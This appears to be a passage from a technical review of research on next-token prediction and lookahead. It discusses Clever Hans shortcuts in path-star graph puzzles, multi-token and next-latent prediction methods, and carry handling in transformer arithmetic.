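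The success of training with intermediate goals and mixed lengths is the strongest evidence that the cheat alone does not prevent learning. Neither method hides nodes, so the cheat still predicts every node after the first, yet the model learns to predict the first node. Both methods are probably inefficient, since each example still contains only one informative node, whereas hiding nodes can create several useful subtasks per example.

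The results also depended on details that have little to do with planning. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried intermediate goals and reported failure. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed training set, a pool of 100 node numbers and a query at the end, the method succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20 under the new conditions. Someone who trained one or two models could easily have concluded that the method never works.

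### What the scratchpads revealed

Another common remedy is a scratchpad, intermediate work that the model writes before its answer. Frydenlund had models list the first and last node of every path and then write the requested path. For the example graph, the list sorted by first node would be 9 58, 31 22, 45 83. The model then only has to look up which first node is paired with the goal.

Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with just two paths. The models learned to identify and sort the first nodes, and when they received a correct list, they wrote the right path every time. But they could not match each first node with its last. With four paths, they got the first pair right a quarter of the time, the second a third of the time, and the third half of the time, the same rates as guessing without repeats.

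Matching 31 with 22 only requires following the edges from 31 until they run out, with no choice between paths. Frydenlund infers from this that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the path and has little to do with planning. The evidence supports the claim about reconstruction well. Frydenlund's view is less of an objection to Bachmann and Nagarajan than it may seem, since they also traced the difficulty to a chain of internal lookups. Pairing the two ends of a path requires such a chain because the scratchpad left out the nodes in between.

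With a second scratchpad, the models had to list the nodes of the correct path in any order. The easiest method would have been to start at the goal and write the path backward, one lookup at a time. The models learned to solve small graphs this way of training, but their pattern of errors on larger ones indicates that they never learned the backward order. They apparently learn even this simple solution only when the training answers show it explicitly.

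Every method eventually failed as paths were added or lengthened. Ranking, for example, solved graphs with two 15-node paths in three of five runs, but never solved graphs with three. Some runs may have failed because training was too short, since many of the unsuccessful ones had already risen above chance. Frydenlund suspects that graphs whose subtasks more closely resemble the full task would help, but did not test this.

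### Search on more varied graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) studies a broader version of the problem. Its graphs can branch and merge but contain no loops. Given a start and a goal, the model has to predict only the next node on a path between them. Since the answer is a single token, teacher forcing has no earlier answer tokens to reveal, and the Clever Hans cheat cannot arise.

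They trained small transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes, with each model's graphs drawn from one of three sources. The first generated edges at random, which rarely produces graphs that require looking more than a step or two ahead. A model trained on these did badly when the goal was further away. The second source was star-shaped graphs with varying numbers and lengths of paths. The third, called balanced, contained equal numbers of problems at each lookahead distance and was designed so that simple heuristics would not work. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on test graphs from all three sources. When its training graphs had lookahead distances of at most 12, the model also worked at 13 and 14, but not beyond.

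To find out how the model did this, the researchers altered individual connections inside it and observed which changes affected the answer. In their reconstruction, the model searches in parallel. It keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1's set contains node 3 and node 3's set contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers are enough for a long path.

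Frydenlund attributes this success to subtask decomposition as well, because the balanced graphs include easy, medium and hard versions of the same search. This would explain why a single-token answer was learnable here but not in the path-star experiments, where all graphs in a run had the same size. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Most of Saparov and colleagues' models had no mask hiding later tokens, and they were trained on almost nine times as many graphs as Frydenlund's.

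Decomposition can make search learnable, but search evidently remains hard to learn. In both lines of work, larger graphs were harder. Saparov and colleagues found that neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its search step by step solved this. Frydenlund reads their results as showing that fewer than 20% of runs on balanced graphs with more than 40 nodes converged.

### Memorising one large graph

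In all these experiments, the model receives a new graph with every question. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained models on a single large path-star graph. Node 31 then always has the same neighbours, and the model has to store the edges in its weights, much as a language model stores facts about the world.

Training combines two kinds of example. In the first, the model receives a node and must predict a neighbour, and these examples cover every edge in both directions. In the second, it receives the last node of a path and must predict the whole path from the start. The second kind covers 75% of the paths, and the test uses the remaining 25%. The model has seen each edge of the test paths individually, but never the complete paths.

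Next-token training succeeded here with both Transformers and Mamba. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models predicted the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. The largest graphs had 10,000 paths, so a random guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Accuracy was also well above chance on a harder graph in which the paths branch at every step.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a model recalling edges from memory could learn the first node even when they removed the later nodes from the loss. Training on the first node alone had always failed when the graph was in the input. This result counts against the explanation that recalling edges is difficult enough to slow down the cheat, giving the model time to learn the backward trace from the later nodes. If that were the explanation, the model should also have learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it does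 in teacherless training, but they found no such order.

### Lookup tables and maps

That result conflicts with the argument that finding the first node means searching an exponential number of chains. The argument assumes that the model stores each edge as a separate fact. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. If Φ(u) is the list of numbers that represents node u inside the model (its embedding), the score for v as a neighbour of u is

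score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The embeddings can be arbitrary because the matrix W is a lookup table that gives a high score only to pairs of nodes that share an edge. The model has to use this table repeatedly to get from the last node of a path to the first. For paths of up to ten steps, this is the same needle-in-a-haystack problem as before.

In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves carry the information. At its simplest,

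score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

This product is larger when the two embeddings point in similar directions, and the model learns similar embeddings for nodes that are close together in the graph, even if they never appeared together in training. A map similarly shows that two towns are close without listing the roads between them.

Suppose the model had memorised the example graph in this way. The embeddings of nodes 31, 60 and 22 would point in roughly one direction, those of 45, 7 and 83 in another, and those of 9, 74 and 58 in a third. To find the first node for goal 22, the model would compare 22 with the start's three neighbours and pick the most similar, 31, in one step, however long the path is. Training can also improve the embeddings gradually, since a slightly better arrangement should make the right neighbour slightly more likely.

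Measurements of the trained models support this account. The embeddings of a path's first and last nodes were closer to each other than to those of other paths, including on held-out test paths. The pattern also appeared when the model was trained only on single edges, so it does not depend on training on path-finding.

In a further test, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings so that the model could not arrange them, then trained the rest of the same transformer on the same task. After 50,000 passes over the data, it still had not learned to find paths. The search argument may therefore be right about chains of lookups but not apply to a model that has learned to avoid them. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It comes from a single kind of intervention, and freezing the embeddings could also hamper learning for other reasons.

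Why training produces a map is an open question. These models can also store the edges in a table, and on small graphs this took two training steps, compared with about a hundred for the map. The map also isn't much more compact than the table on simple graphs like these.

On the large graphs, however, models trained on edges in only one direction failed to find paths from the start, and extra blank tokens before the answer made learning faster. More importantly, the method depends on node 31 staying in the same place in the graph. In the original puzzle, 31 belongs to a different path in every example, so no fixed embedding can record where it leads. Next-token training can therefore get around a long chain of lookups when the graph stays the same, but this result doesn't solve the puzzle with new graphs.

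### How much of the original claim survives

Unmodified training on path-star graphs with shuffled edges and a fixed path length still failed with more seeds, far more data and smaller pools of node numbers. Nearly all of these models predicted the later nodes perfectly and the first one at chance, which matches Bachmann and Nagarajan's description of the cheat. These results are enough to support their narrower claim that next-token training is not guaranteed to succeed.

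The experiments are evidence against blaming the cheat or teacher forcing by itself. With intermediate goals or mixed lengths, the models learned the first node even though the cheat was still available. The two explanations are compatible if the cheat is one way of losing the easier subtasks. In the original puzzle, those subtasks could only come from the later nodes, so a model that loses them there fails to learn the first node. If the dataset also contains the subtasks elsewhere, the model can learn the first node despite the cheat.

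Frydenlund goes further and calls the original claim, along with the conjecture that the failure extends to more complex planning tasks, unfounded or at least extremely limited. That is a fair reply to the view that teacher-forced models can't learn to look ahead. But every success required a change to the data, the input or the loss, usually chosen by someone who already knew how the puzzle works. Bachmann and Nagarajan were more concerned about new tasks where nobody has provided such help, and the path-star results cannot show how common those tasks are.

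The claim that decomposition is necessary is also stronger than the evidence. Frydenlund shows that it helps in several different forms, but acknowledges having no explanation for why it would be required. Some of the results suggest that it isn't always necessary. Keeping the edges of each path in order made small graphs learnable without adding easier subtasks. So did adding copies of each graph with different goals, when the model had a separate encoder. The models that memorised one large graph learned the first node with no supervision on the steps in between, although they practised each edge separately.

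Researchers still use the puzzle to test new training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), for instance, reports close to 100% accuracy for its own method and notes that next-token models struggle. Frydenlund argues against this use because a method may succeed by fixing problems peculiar to shuffled edge lists rather than by improving the model's ability to plan. Predictions about language models also call for caution, since neither side tested language models on this point. Frydenlund expects the effect on them to be small because one token rarely fully determines the next in ordinary text, but sees a greater risk as developers train more on symbolic reasoning problems, where one token often does.

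## Training models to predict several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. The model still receives the correct tokens so far, so this is a milder change than teacherless training, which hides the whole correct path. It works well on small graphs, and developers now train many large language models with it, but the evidence that it removes shortcuts in those models is much weaker.

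### What the extra targets add

In the usual research design, one shared network feeds k output heads, and head m predicts the token m steps ahead. With p for the question and r₁, r₂ and so on for the correct answer, the loss is

Loss = −Σᵢ Σₘ log Pₘ(rᵢ₊ₘ₋₁ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁), for m = 1 to k

With k = 1, this is the next-token loss. Many versions average the loss over the heads or give the extra heads less weight. During generation, the model can use only the first head and write one token at a time. The extra targets then affect the answer only through their effect on the shared network's weights during training.

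For the example graph, where the correct path is 12, 31, 60, 22, three heads would have these targets:

| Correct path so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 | 60 | 22 |
| 12, 31 | 60 | 22 | – |
| 12, 31, 60 | 22 | – | – |

In the first row, head 2 has to predict 60 before 31 has appeared in the input. No edge joins 12 to 60, and following two edges from 12 could lead to 60, 7 or 74. Only the goal, 22, shows that 60 is correct, because the edge into 22 comes from 60. Head 2 therefore needs one backward lookup, while head 1 needs two and head 3 can copy the goal from the query. The tasks of heads 2 and 3 are the easier versions of the first-node problem that the cheat normally hides, so multi-token prediction is another form of subtask decomposition.

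The inputs are still the correct tokens, so this is teacher forcing with different targets. Head 1 can still use the cheat everywhere after the first node, and in the second row head 2 can reach 22 by following two edges forward from 31.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, point out that exposure bias also remains, so a mistake in one block of tokens can lead to errors in the next. To address this, they train the heads on randomly masked contexts as well as complete ones. This method had the best average score on four of the five language models they tried, beating ordinary multi-token prediction by up to 2.46 points.

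### Star graphs and binary trees

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. During testing, every model wrote the path one node at a time. With 500,000 training graphs, a 16-million-parameter model trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy. Next-token models stayed at 50%, the score for guessing, and neither more graphs nor more parameters helped.

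Surprisingly, one extra token was enough. On a five-node path, the second head's target from the start is still two backward lookups from the goal, compared with three for the first node after the start. But one position later, its target is only one lookup away, so the targets increase in difficulty by one lookup at a time.

The researchers built a second puzzle to test whether the benefit comes only from avoiding the cheat. In this puzzle, every node before the end of the path branches in two. The previous node narrows the next one down to two candidates but never determines it, so the cheat doesn't work. Next-token models began to learn this puzzle and improved with more data and more parameters. Multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. Huang and colleagues conclude that multi-token prediction does more than disable the cheat.

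The conclusion is reasonable, but the binary tree differs from the star graph in another way. At the last branch, the goal is one of the two candidates, so the choice needs no lookup. The branch before it needs one lookup, the branch before that needs two, and so on back to the start. The correct prefix therefore turns each example into a series of progressively easier problems, much like the split trees in Frydenlund's experiments. The partial success of next-token training fits the decomposition account and the cheat account equally well.

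Huang and colleagues also warn that a fixed graph shape allows only a finite number of problems. A next-token model with enough data and capacity might score perfectly by memorising them, so the researchers consider the comparison more meaningful when data or capacity is limited.

### Countdown and 3-SAT

They then tried two tasks that are less like path-finding. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. From 11, 14, 40 and 97, it can make 19 as (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Their formulas had 7 variables and 45 clauses, which is very restrictive because a random assignment would satisfy 45 random three-variable clauses only about once in 400 attempts.

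These are the percentages of correct answers by the number of tokens predicted in training:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The experiment doesn't explain the large difference between the tasks. One possible explanation is that 3-SAT is closer to the path-star puzzle. Once most of the correct values are in the input, the clauses often determine the rest, so the first few values are the hardest to predict. With seven heads, the model has to predict about as many tokens as there are variables before seeing any of their values.

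The small gain on Countdown may not be typical. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, multi-token prediction raised accuracy on the same kind of puzzle from 33.1% to 57.3%. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 46.4% to 58.9% on target numbers that never appeared in training. Huang and colleagues used a million training problems, twice as many as the next-latent study, and their next-token model already scored much higher. The additional training data may have left less room for predicting extra tokens to improve accuracy.

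### How a two-layer model learns to work backward

Huang and colleagues also proved how the extra target can lead a network to trace the path from the goal. Their proof covers two paths of three nodes. A suitable input looks like this, with the goal placed before the start:

```
12 9 | 31 22 | 9 58 | 12 31 / 22 12
```

The model has to write 31, the parent of 22. Two layers are enough:

1. At every position, layer 1 fetches the token one place back. At the final 12 it fetches the goal, 22. At the 22 in the edge list it fetches 31.
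2. Layer 2 looks for the goal in the edge list, finds the 22 there, and passes on the 31 that layer 1 fetched at that position.

With two-token prediction, the second head's target is the goal, which is always one place before the end of the input. In the simplified model, this head reads directly from layer 1. Its loss therefore trains layer 1 to look one place back, regardless of layer 2's state. After that, layer 2 only has to learn to match the goal to its copy in the edge list.

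In next-token training, the only target for this step is 31. The training signal reaches layer 1 through layer 2, which at first gives every position equal weight. The 31 is always somewhere in the edge list and never in the place just before the end. On average, the first updates therefore push layer 1 away from looking one place back, even though the solution needs it to do that and the network can represent the solution.

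The theorem covers a much narrower setting than the experiments. The researchers fix some weights at zero, make others depend only on the distance between positions, and train layer 1 first, then freeze it before training layer 2. Their result on next-token training describes the direction of the first updates, not where training ends. In a standard transformer, every prediction head sits above the last layer, so the layers are less clearly separated.

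The three-node graph also needs only one backward lookup, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about chains of lookups doesn't apply to it. The proof therefore identifies another obstacle, which can arise without a chain. The two-layer solution doesn't find a complete path either. After receiving the correct node 31, the model writes 31 again instead of the next node, 22.

A larger experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some support for the mechanism. They trained a standard eight-layer transformer on a million graphs, each with five paths of five nodes. Next-token training reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but 20% on new ones, while three-token prediction reached 100% on both. When choosing the first node, the next-token model attended mainly to the start, while the three-token model attended mainly to the goal. Attention patterns show where a network gets information but not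 how it uses that information, so they are weaker evidence than an intervention on the network would be.

### Predicting the order of tokens

Predicting the exact token four steps ahead may be harder than necessary. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, a second output layer ranks upcoming tokens by order of appearance, much as in Frydenlund's ranking method. A token d steps away gets the score W − d, where W is the window size, and a softmax turns the scores into target proportions. Before the model writes 31, the targets would be about 67% for 31, 24% for 60 and 9% for 22. The order provides the same information about the goal as separate heads would, without requiring the model to assign each node to an exact position.

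The study compared this method with two kinds of multi-token prediction on 300,000 training graphs per setting. The table gives the percentage of correct paths:

| Training | 3 paths, 3 nodes | 3 paths, 5 nodes | 5 paths, 3 nodes | 5 paths, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens, separate heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four tokens, separate heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
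| Two tokens, DeepSeek design | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek design | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Huang and colleagues solved graphs with five paths of five nodes using three-token prediction, a larger network and more than three times as many examples, so the failure of every other method on graphs of this size doesn't reflect a fixed limit of multi-token prediction. The models that scored 0.1% were far below chance, so they hadn't learned to follow a path either.

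DeepSeek's design chains its extra modules, and the module that predicts the second token also receives the correct first token. On the example graph, it would have 31 in its input when it predicts 60, so the edge lookup would work again. This may be why the design stayed at chance on both graphs with five-node paths, although it solved those with three-node paths.

### Predicting backward, jointly or in hidden states

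*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds a second encoder that reads the end of the sequence backward. The model takes a beginning and an ending, and predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If the ending is just 22, the second target is 60, the first step of the backward trace. When the model generates, the ending is empty. The method beat all its competitors on the star graphs in the original paper. But it has to learn from many pairs of beginnings and endings, and in the next-latent study it trained less than a third as fast as that study's own method.

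Separate heads each predict their own token without using the others' predictions. Ahn, Lamb and Langford proposed joint multi-token prediction in 2025. This method models the probability of the upcoming tokens together and forces the information through a narrow part of the network. The aim is to make a single internal state summarise what the model needs to predict all of them.

Next-latent prediction trains a model's hidden states directly. At each position, a transformer produces a hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. A small helper network takes this state and the correct next token and predicts the hidden state at the next position. After training, the model can write text without the helper.

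The next-latent study tested all of these methods on the puzzle in its original form. Next-latent prediction stayed close to 100% accuracy on graphs with two paths of ten nodes, five paths of five, and seven paths of seven. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on the third, and neither joint nor multi-token prediction solved all three. Earlier papers had reported better results for the Belief State Transformer and joint prediction, but they used 50 node numbers instead of 100 and new graphs at every step instead of a fixed set. The joint prediction paper and the next-latent study share authors, so careless testing is unlikely to explain joint prediction's weaker results.

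On Countdown, next-latent prediction had a larger advantage when models were trained to predict one extra step than when they were trained to predict eight. With one extra step, it scored 54.8%, against 39.2% for multi-token prediction and 39.0% for joint prediction. With eight, the scores were 58.7%, 57.3% and 55.0%. Predicting hidden states seems to provide much of the benefit of a long horizon even when the horizon is short.

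Part of the study's explanation is a theorem that if the model predicts every next token perfectly and the helper predicts every hidden state perfectly, each hidden state must contain everything in the past that matters for the future. However, a perfect next-token predictor would already solve the path-star puzzle. Like the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction, the theorem describes a successful model but doesn't show that training will find it.

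### Putting the future into the training text

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the data but not the network or teacher forcing. In some training examples, they inserted a copy of part of the later path, between markers, before the first decision. For the example graph, the answer becomes 12, [60], 31, 60, 22. The edge lookup doesn't work here because the model has to predict 60 straight after 12. It can then find 31 as the parent of 60. They never inserted the first node itself.

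Models trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes, even when they wrote the answer in the ordinary way. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes, their accuracy stayed near 50%. When the model first wrote its own intermediate nodes between the markers, accuracy was 91% if training had varied which nodes appeared there and 57% if the choice had been fixed.

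The low and high scores on the longer path suggest that the method helps in two ways. On short paths, the network learned from the altered examples to work out the first node internally. On the longer path, it mostly needed to write down an intermediate result. The method also helped on traces of an algorithm that finds connected groups in a graph, where accuracy on size-15 problems rose from 27% to 48%. However, the researchers knew where the hard decision was in the path-star graphs and put the hint there, and people usually don't know this in advance for ordinary text.

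### From Meta's experiments to frontier models

Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta applied multi-token prediction to large decoder-only language models in 2024. They found gains in coding and mathematics, but according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, the method harmed small models and helped only those above roughly one to three billion parameters. For coding, predicting eight tokens was worse than predicting four, and scores on standard language benchmarks didn't improve.

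DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, was the first large frontier model to use the method in pretraining. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that adopted DeepSeek-V3's design. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) also lists Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 as using some form of multi-token prediction.

This popularity is weak evidence that the extra heads help with planning, because they also make generation faster. In speculative decoding, the extra heads draft several tokens, and the main model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement. In seven-billion-parameter models with four-token prediction, separate heads averaged about 2.4 accepted tokens per pass, and the DeepSeek design averaged about 3. Teoh considers this speed the more important advantage.

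### The cost to next-token accuracy

The extra targets can make a model worse at predicting the next token. The next-latent study pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Next-token training reached 10.52. Training on one extra step raised this to 10.83 with next-latent prediction, 10.90 with separate heads and 11.08 with joint prediction. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks hardly changed, at 58.8% with next-token training and between 58.6% and 59.2% with the other methods.

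Czinczoll and colleagues found the same cost in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, even though the multi-token models trained on 12% to 21% more text to allow for their extra weights. They propose a measure called anticipation cost:

anticipation cost = increase in next-token loss / gain in accuracy on later tokens

The loss is measured in bits per byte of text. The gain is measured by freezing the trained model and fitting a linear classifier that predicts later tokens from its final hidden state. If an objective adds 0.02 bits per byte to the loss and raises the classifier's accuracy by four percentage points, the loss increases by 0.005 bits per byte for each point gained.

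LightMTP, the paper's own method, had the smallest increase in next-token loss per unit of gain in anticipation. It uses a small head to predict the model's own hidden states several steps ahead from only the current state, not the tokens in between. One version matched the next-token model's loss exactly. The ratio was about a hundred times higher for the DeepSeek design than for the best LightMTP version. It was similarly high for Future Summaries, which predicts the states of a separate model trained to read right to left. Future Summaries barely changed next-token loss, so its high ratio probably reflects a small gain in anticipation. A high ratio can therefore mean either that an objective does harm or that it does little. The measured gain also includes only information that a linear classifier can find in the last layer.

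Teoh explains part of this drawback by splitting the training signal in two. Suppose the second head gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, and the model's ordinary next-token head will give it 0.7 once the token in between is known. The second head's error of 0.8 is the sum of the 0.5 gap between the heads and the next-token head's own error of 0.3. The gap trains the network to anticipate its own later prediction. The next-token head's error is mostly noise, and it accounts for more of the signal's variation as models grow. Removing that error from the shared network's updates gave lower next-token perplexity than standard multi-token prediction at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

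### Whether the gains at scale come from removing a shortcut

Some of the improvements are on tasks where a planning shortcut is unlikely to have been the problem. At seven billion parameters, the largest gain from token-order prediction was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score rose from 24.3% to 30.9%. In the same comparison, four-token prediction with separate heads scored below next-token training on most of the general benchmarks. This may be partly because the researchers removed three layers from the shared network to make room for the extra heads.

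Multi-token models may do better at coding partly because they make fewer simple mistakes. When Czinczoll and colleagues sorted failed Python programs by type of error, all the multi-token models had fewer errors such as undefined names and bad indentation than the next-token model did. They interpret this as better local coherence, which doesn't necessarily mean the models understand the task better.

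Their Countdown results are stronger evidence of planning. After each equation, they checked whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target. From the first equation onward, most of the multi-token models kept the target within reach more often than the next-token model did, so they chose better early steps as well as making fewer errors. But the models were trained directly on this puzzle. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that models trained to predict several tokens can still learn shortcuts that bypass the rules of an environment.

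Adding training data can distinguish a model that can't learn a skill from one that learns it slowly. On star graphs, next-token models stayed at chance however many examples they received, as would be expected if a shortcut blocked learning, but on binary trees they improved with more data. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), a basic two-token model beat the next-token model on a block-stacking puzzle by 5.6 points with the smallest training set, but by only 1.4 points with the largest. A more complex version with a six-layer extra module kept a lead of more than seven points, so more data doesn't always close the gap.

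The results of the large pretraining comparisons look more like those on the binary trees than those on the star graphs. Next-token models rarely get stuck, and the differences between them and multi-token models are mostly small and vary by task. Extra training signal per example, better internal representations and differences in model size could all produce this pattern. But the benchmarks can't rule out shortcuts at a few hard tokens, because they don't separate the early decisions in an answer from the easier tokens that follow.

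## Arithmetic and Sudoku: when the order of the answer decides

In ordinary text it is hard to say which tokens require lookahead. In addition it is easy. These two sums differ only in the last digit of one number, and the answers have four digits so that they line up:

```
748 + 257 = 1005
748 + 251 = 0999
```

The tens add up to 9 and so do the hundreds, so a carry from the units passes through both columns into the thousands and changes every digit of the answer. A model that writes from left to right has to add the units before it can write the first digit, which makes this a lookahead task.

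Written from right to left, the answers are 5001 and 9990, and no digit requires lookahead. For 748 + 257, the model adds 8 and 7 and writes 5. It then adds 4, 5 and the carry and writes 0. The hundreds digit depends on whether the tens produced a carry. The 0 just written shows that they did, because 4 + 5 gives a 0 only when an incoming carry brings the sum to 10. A model that relies on the correct earlier digits in this way is doing addition properly.

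### Reversed digits

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. With the answer's digits in the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With the digits reversed, the model went from failing at addition to near-perfect accuracy as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples.

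The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of order. Padding numbers to a fixed length had helped in both orders, but in the final version only the reversed examples had a marker symbol that served the same purpose.

Bachmann and Nagarajan padded all the numbers in their own three-digit addition experiment. They trained a small transformer in three ways, with examples drawn from all possible sums except those set aside for testing. The model learned fastest with reversed answers, slightly slower with teacherless training on answers in the usual order, and slowest with standard training.

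They take the advantage of teacherless training as a hint that the standard model learns some form of Clever Hans cheat, but acknowledge that the cheat is harder to identify here than in the graph puzzle. One possibility they suggest is that the leading digits of an answer give information about the later ones. For example, if two random single digits add up to ten or more, the units digit is more likely to be small, since nine pairs of digits make 10 and only one makes 18.

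The sums at the start of this section allow a more exact shortcut. Once the correct first digit is in the input, the model can predict the next two without using the units. Those two columns each add up to 9, so both become 0 if a carry passes through them and stay 9 if it doesn't. A first digit of 1 therefore means the next two are 0s, and a first digit of 0 means they are 9s. Teacher forcing supplies the first digit, so predicting those two tokens gives the model no practice at tracing the carry.

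With random digits, only about one column in ten sums to 9. In the other columns, the model still has to check for a carry from the right, so the training data contains many easier versions of the hard step. This may be why standard training only slows the learning of addition, whereas it blocks learning in the graph puzzle.

### Looking one digit ahead

Carries rarely travel through several columns, so a model can do well by checking only the next column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) present evidence in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models do this. They tested three open models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on sums answered without intermediate steps.

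Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and m the largest carry that could enter that column, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four. The carry out of the column then lies between

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + m) / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the carry is certain. In 147 + 293 the tens add up to 13, so both values are 1 and the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, the values are 0 and 1, and a model using this rule has to guess between 3 and 4.

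Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, not one time in 19. Correcting this lowers the prediction for two numbers to about 95%. Gemma and Mistral scored between 94.6% and 98.0% with two numbers. Gemma scored at least 97%, so it probably does somewhat better than the rule.

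The targeted tests are more convincing. Gemma and Mistral did well on the first digit of the answer except when the tens digits added up to 9. In those cases they made many errors, whether the ones digits produced a carry (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142). Llama-3 writes three digits as a single token, so the researchers tested it on six-digit sums, where it has to produce one group of three before the next. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry into the first group started more than one digit away.

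They also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Gemma and Mistral as the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, so the models had apparently not computed it yet. The study did not cover larger models, and it can't show whether teacher forcing produced this behavior, since the rule uses only digits from the question.

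*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learn the digits of a sum starting with the most significant one, the reverse of the order in which people calculate. A model can learn the first digit early because the leading digits of the two numbers are usually enough to get it right. Getting it right every time still requires lookahead, because a carry from the later digits can change it.

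### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues examined whether models reach correct answers to multi-step problems by a general method or by reusing familiar pieces of work. They broke each calculation into a graph of steps. In 47 × 36, for instance, 7 × 6 = 42 gives a digit of 2 and a carry of 4, which enters the next step. For every step, they counted how often the same chain of work leading up to it had appeared in the training data.

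The chains were more common in the training data when the model's final answer was correct. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the correct answers may come from pattern matching rather than general reasoning. The evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't prove this, although they did compare chains of the same depth. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite the work as an example of shortcuts that fail on longer numbers.

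Reversing the digits is not enough for transformers to learn multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with every number written units digit first. It got about 81% of the answer digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as a₀, a₁ and so on and b₀, b₁ and so on. The total for column k of the answer is

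tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋, summing over all i + j = k

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer and the rest carries over. The table works this out for 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. Its last column gives the result for each position over the whole training run, not for this one product:

| Answer digit, from the right | Products to add | Total with carry | Digit written | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
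| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | learned early |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 6 | learned early |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 9 | learned later |
| 4 | 4 | 49 | 9 | never learned |
| 5 | 3 | 27 | 7 | never learned |
| 6 | 2 | 17 | 7 | never learned |
| 7 | 1 | 41 | 1 | never learned |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | learned early |

The carry in addition is always 0 or 1, and the previous answer digit and two input digits are enough to determine it. Multiplication can produce much larger carries. The 9 in the fourth position could come from 9, 19, 29 or a higher total, so the model has to recompute that column's four products to find that the carry is 4.

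The eighth digit is easy partly because of teacher forcing. The leading digits give 8 × 5 = 40, and the correct seventh digit, 1, is in the input, so the total must be 41 or 51. The rough size of the two factors points to 41, so the eighth digit is 4. This would be a Clever Hans cheat, since the model can't produce the seventh digit itself, but Bai and colleagues do not test for it.

They attribute the failure on the middle digits to missing long-range dependencies. When they changed a single digit in one of the factors, the standard model's predictions for the middle digits did not respond as they should have. They then added a second training target, which required a small linear output to predict the total tₖ at each answer position. With this addition, the same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy.

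Teacher forcing was used throughout, so it can't be the whole cause. The extra target is a form of subtask decomposition, like Frydenlund's modifications to the graph puzzle. The paper's claim that a larger network doesn't help is less well supported, because the paper cites earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95%.

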